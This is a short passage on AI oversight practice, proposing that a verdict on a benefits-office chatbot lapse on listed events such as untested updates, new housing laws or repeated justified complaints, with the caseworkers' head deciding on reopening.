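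Reopening means that a verdict lapses when certain events occur, and the file should list these events before anyone has an interest in explaining them away. For the benefits chatbot, they could include an untested update, a new housing law, or three justified complaints from similar residents within a month. An official investigation is also a good reason to re-examine a duty, but DSA auditors have tended to respond to one by not reaching a conclusion. Someone other than the manager responsible for the launch should decide whether to reopen the verdict. At the benefits office, that could be the head of the caseworkers, whose staff will meet any wrongly refused residents who come in.
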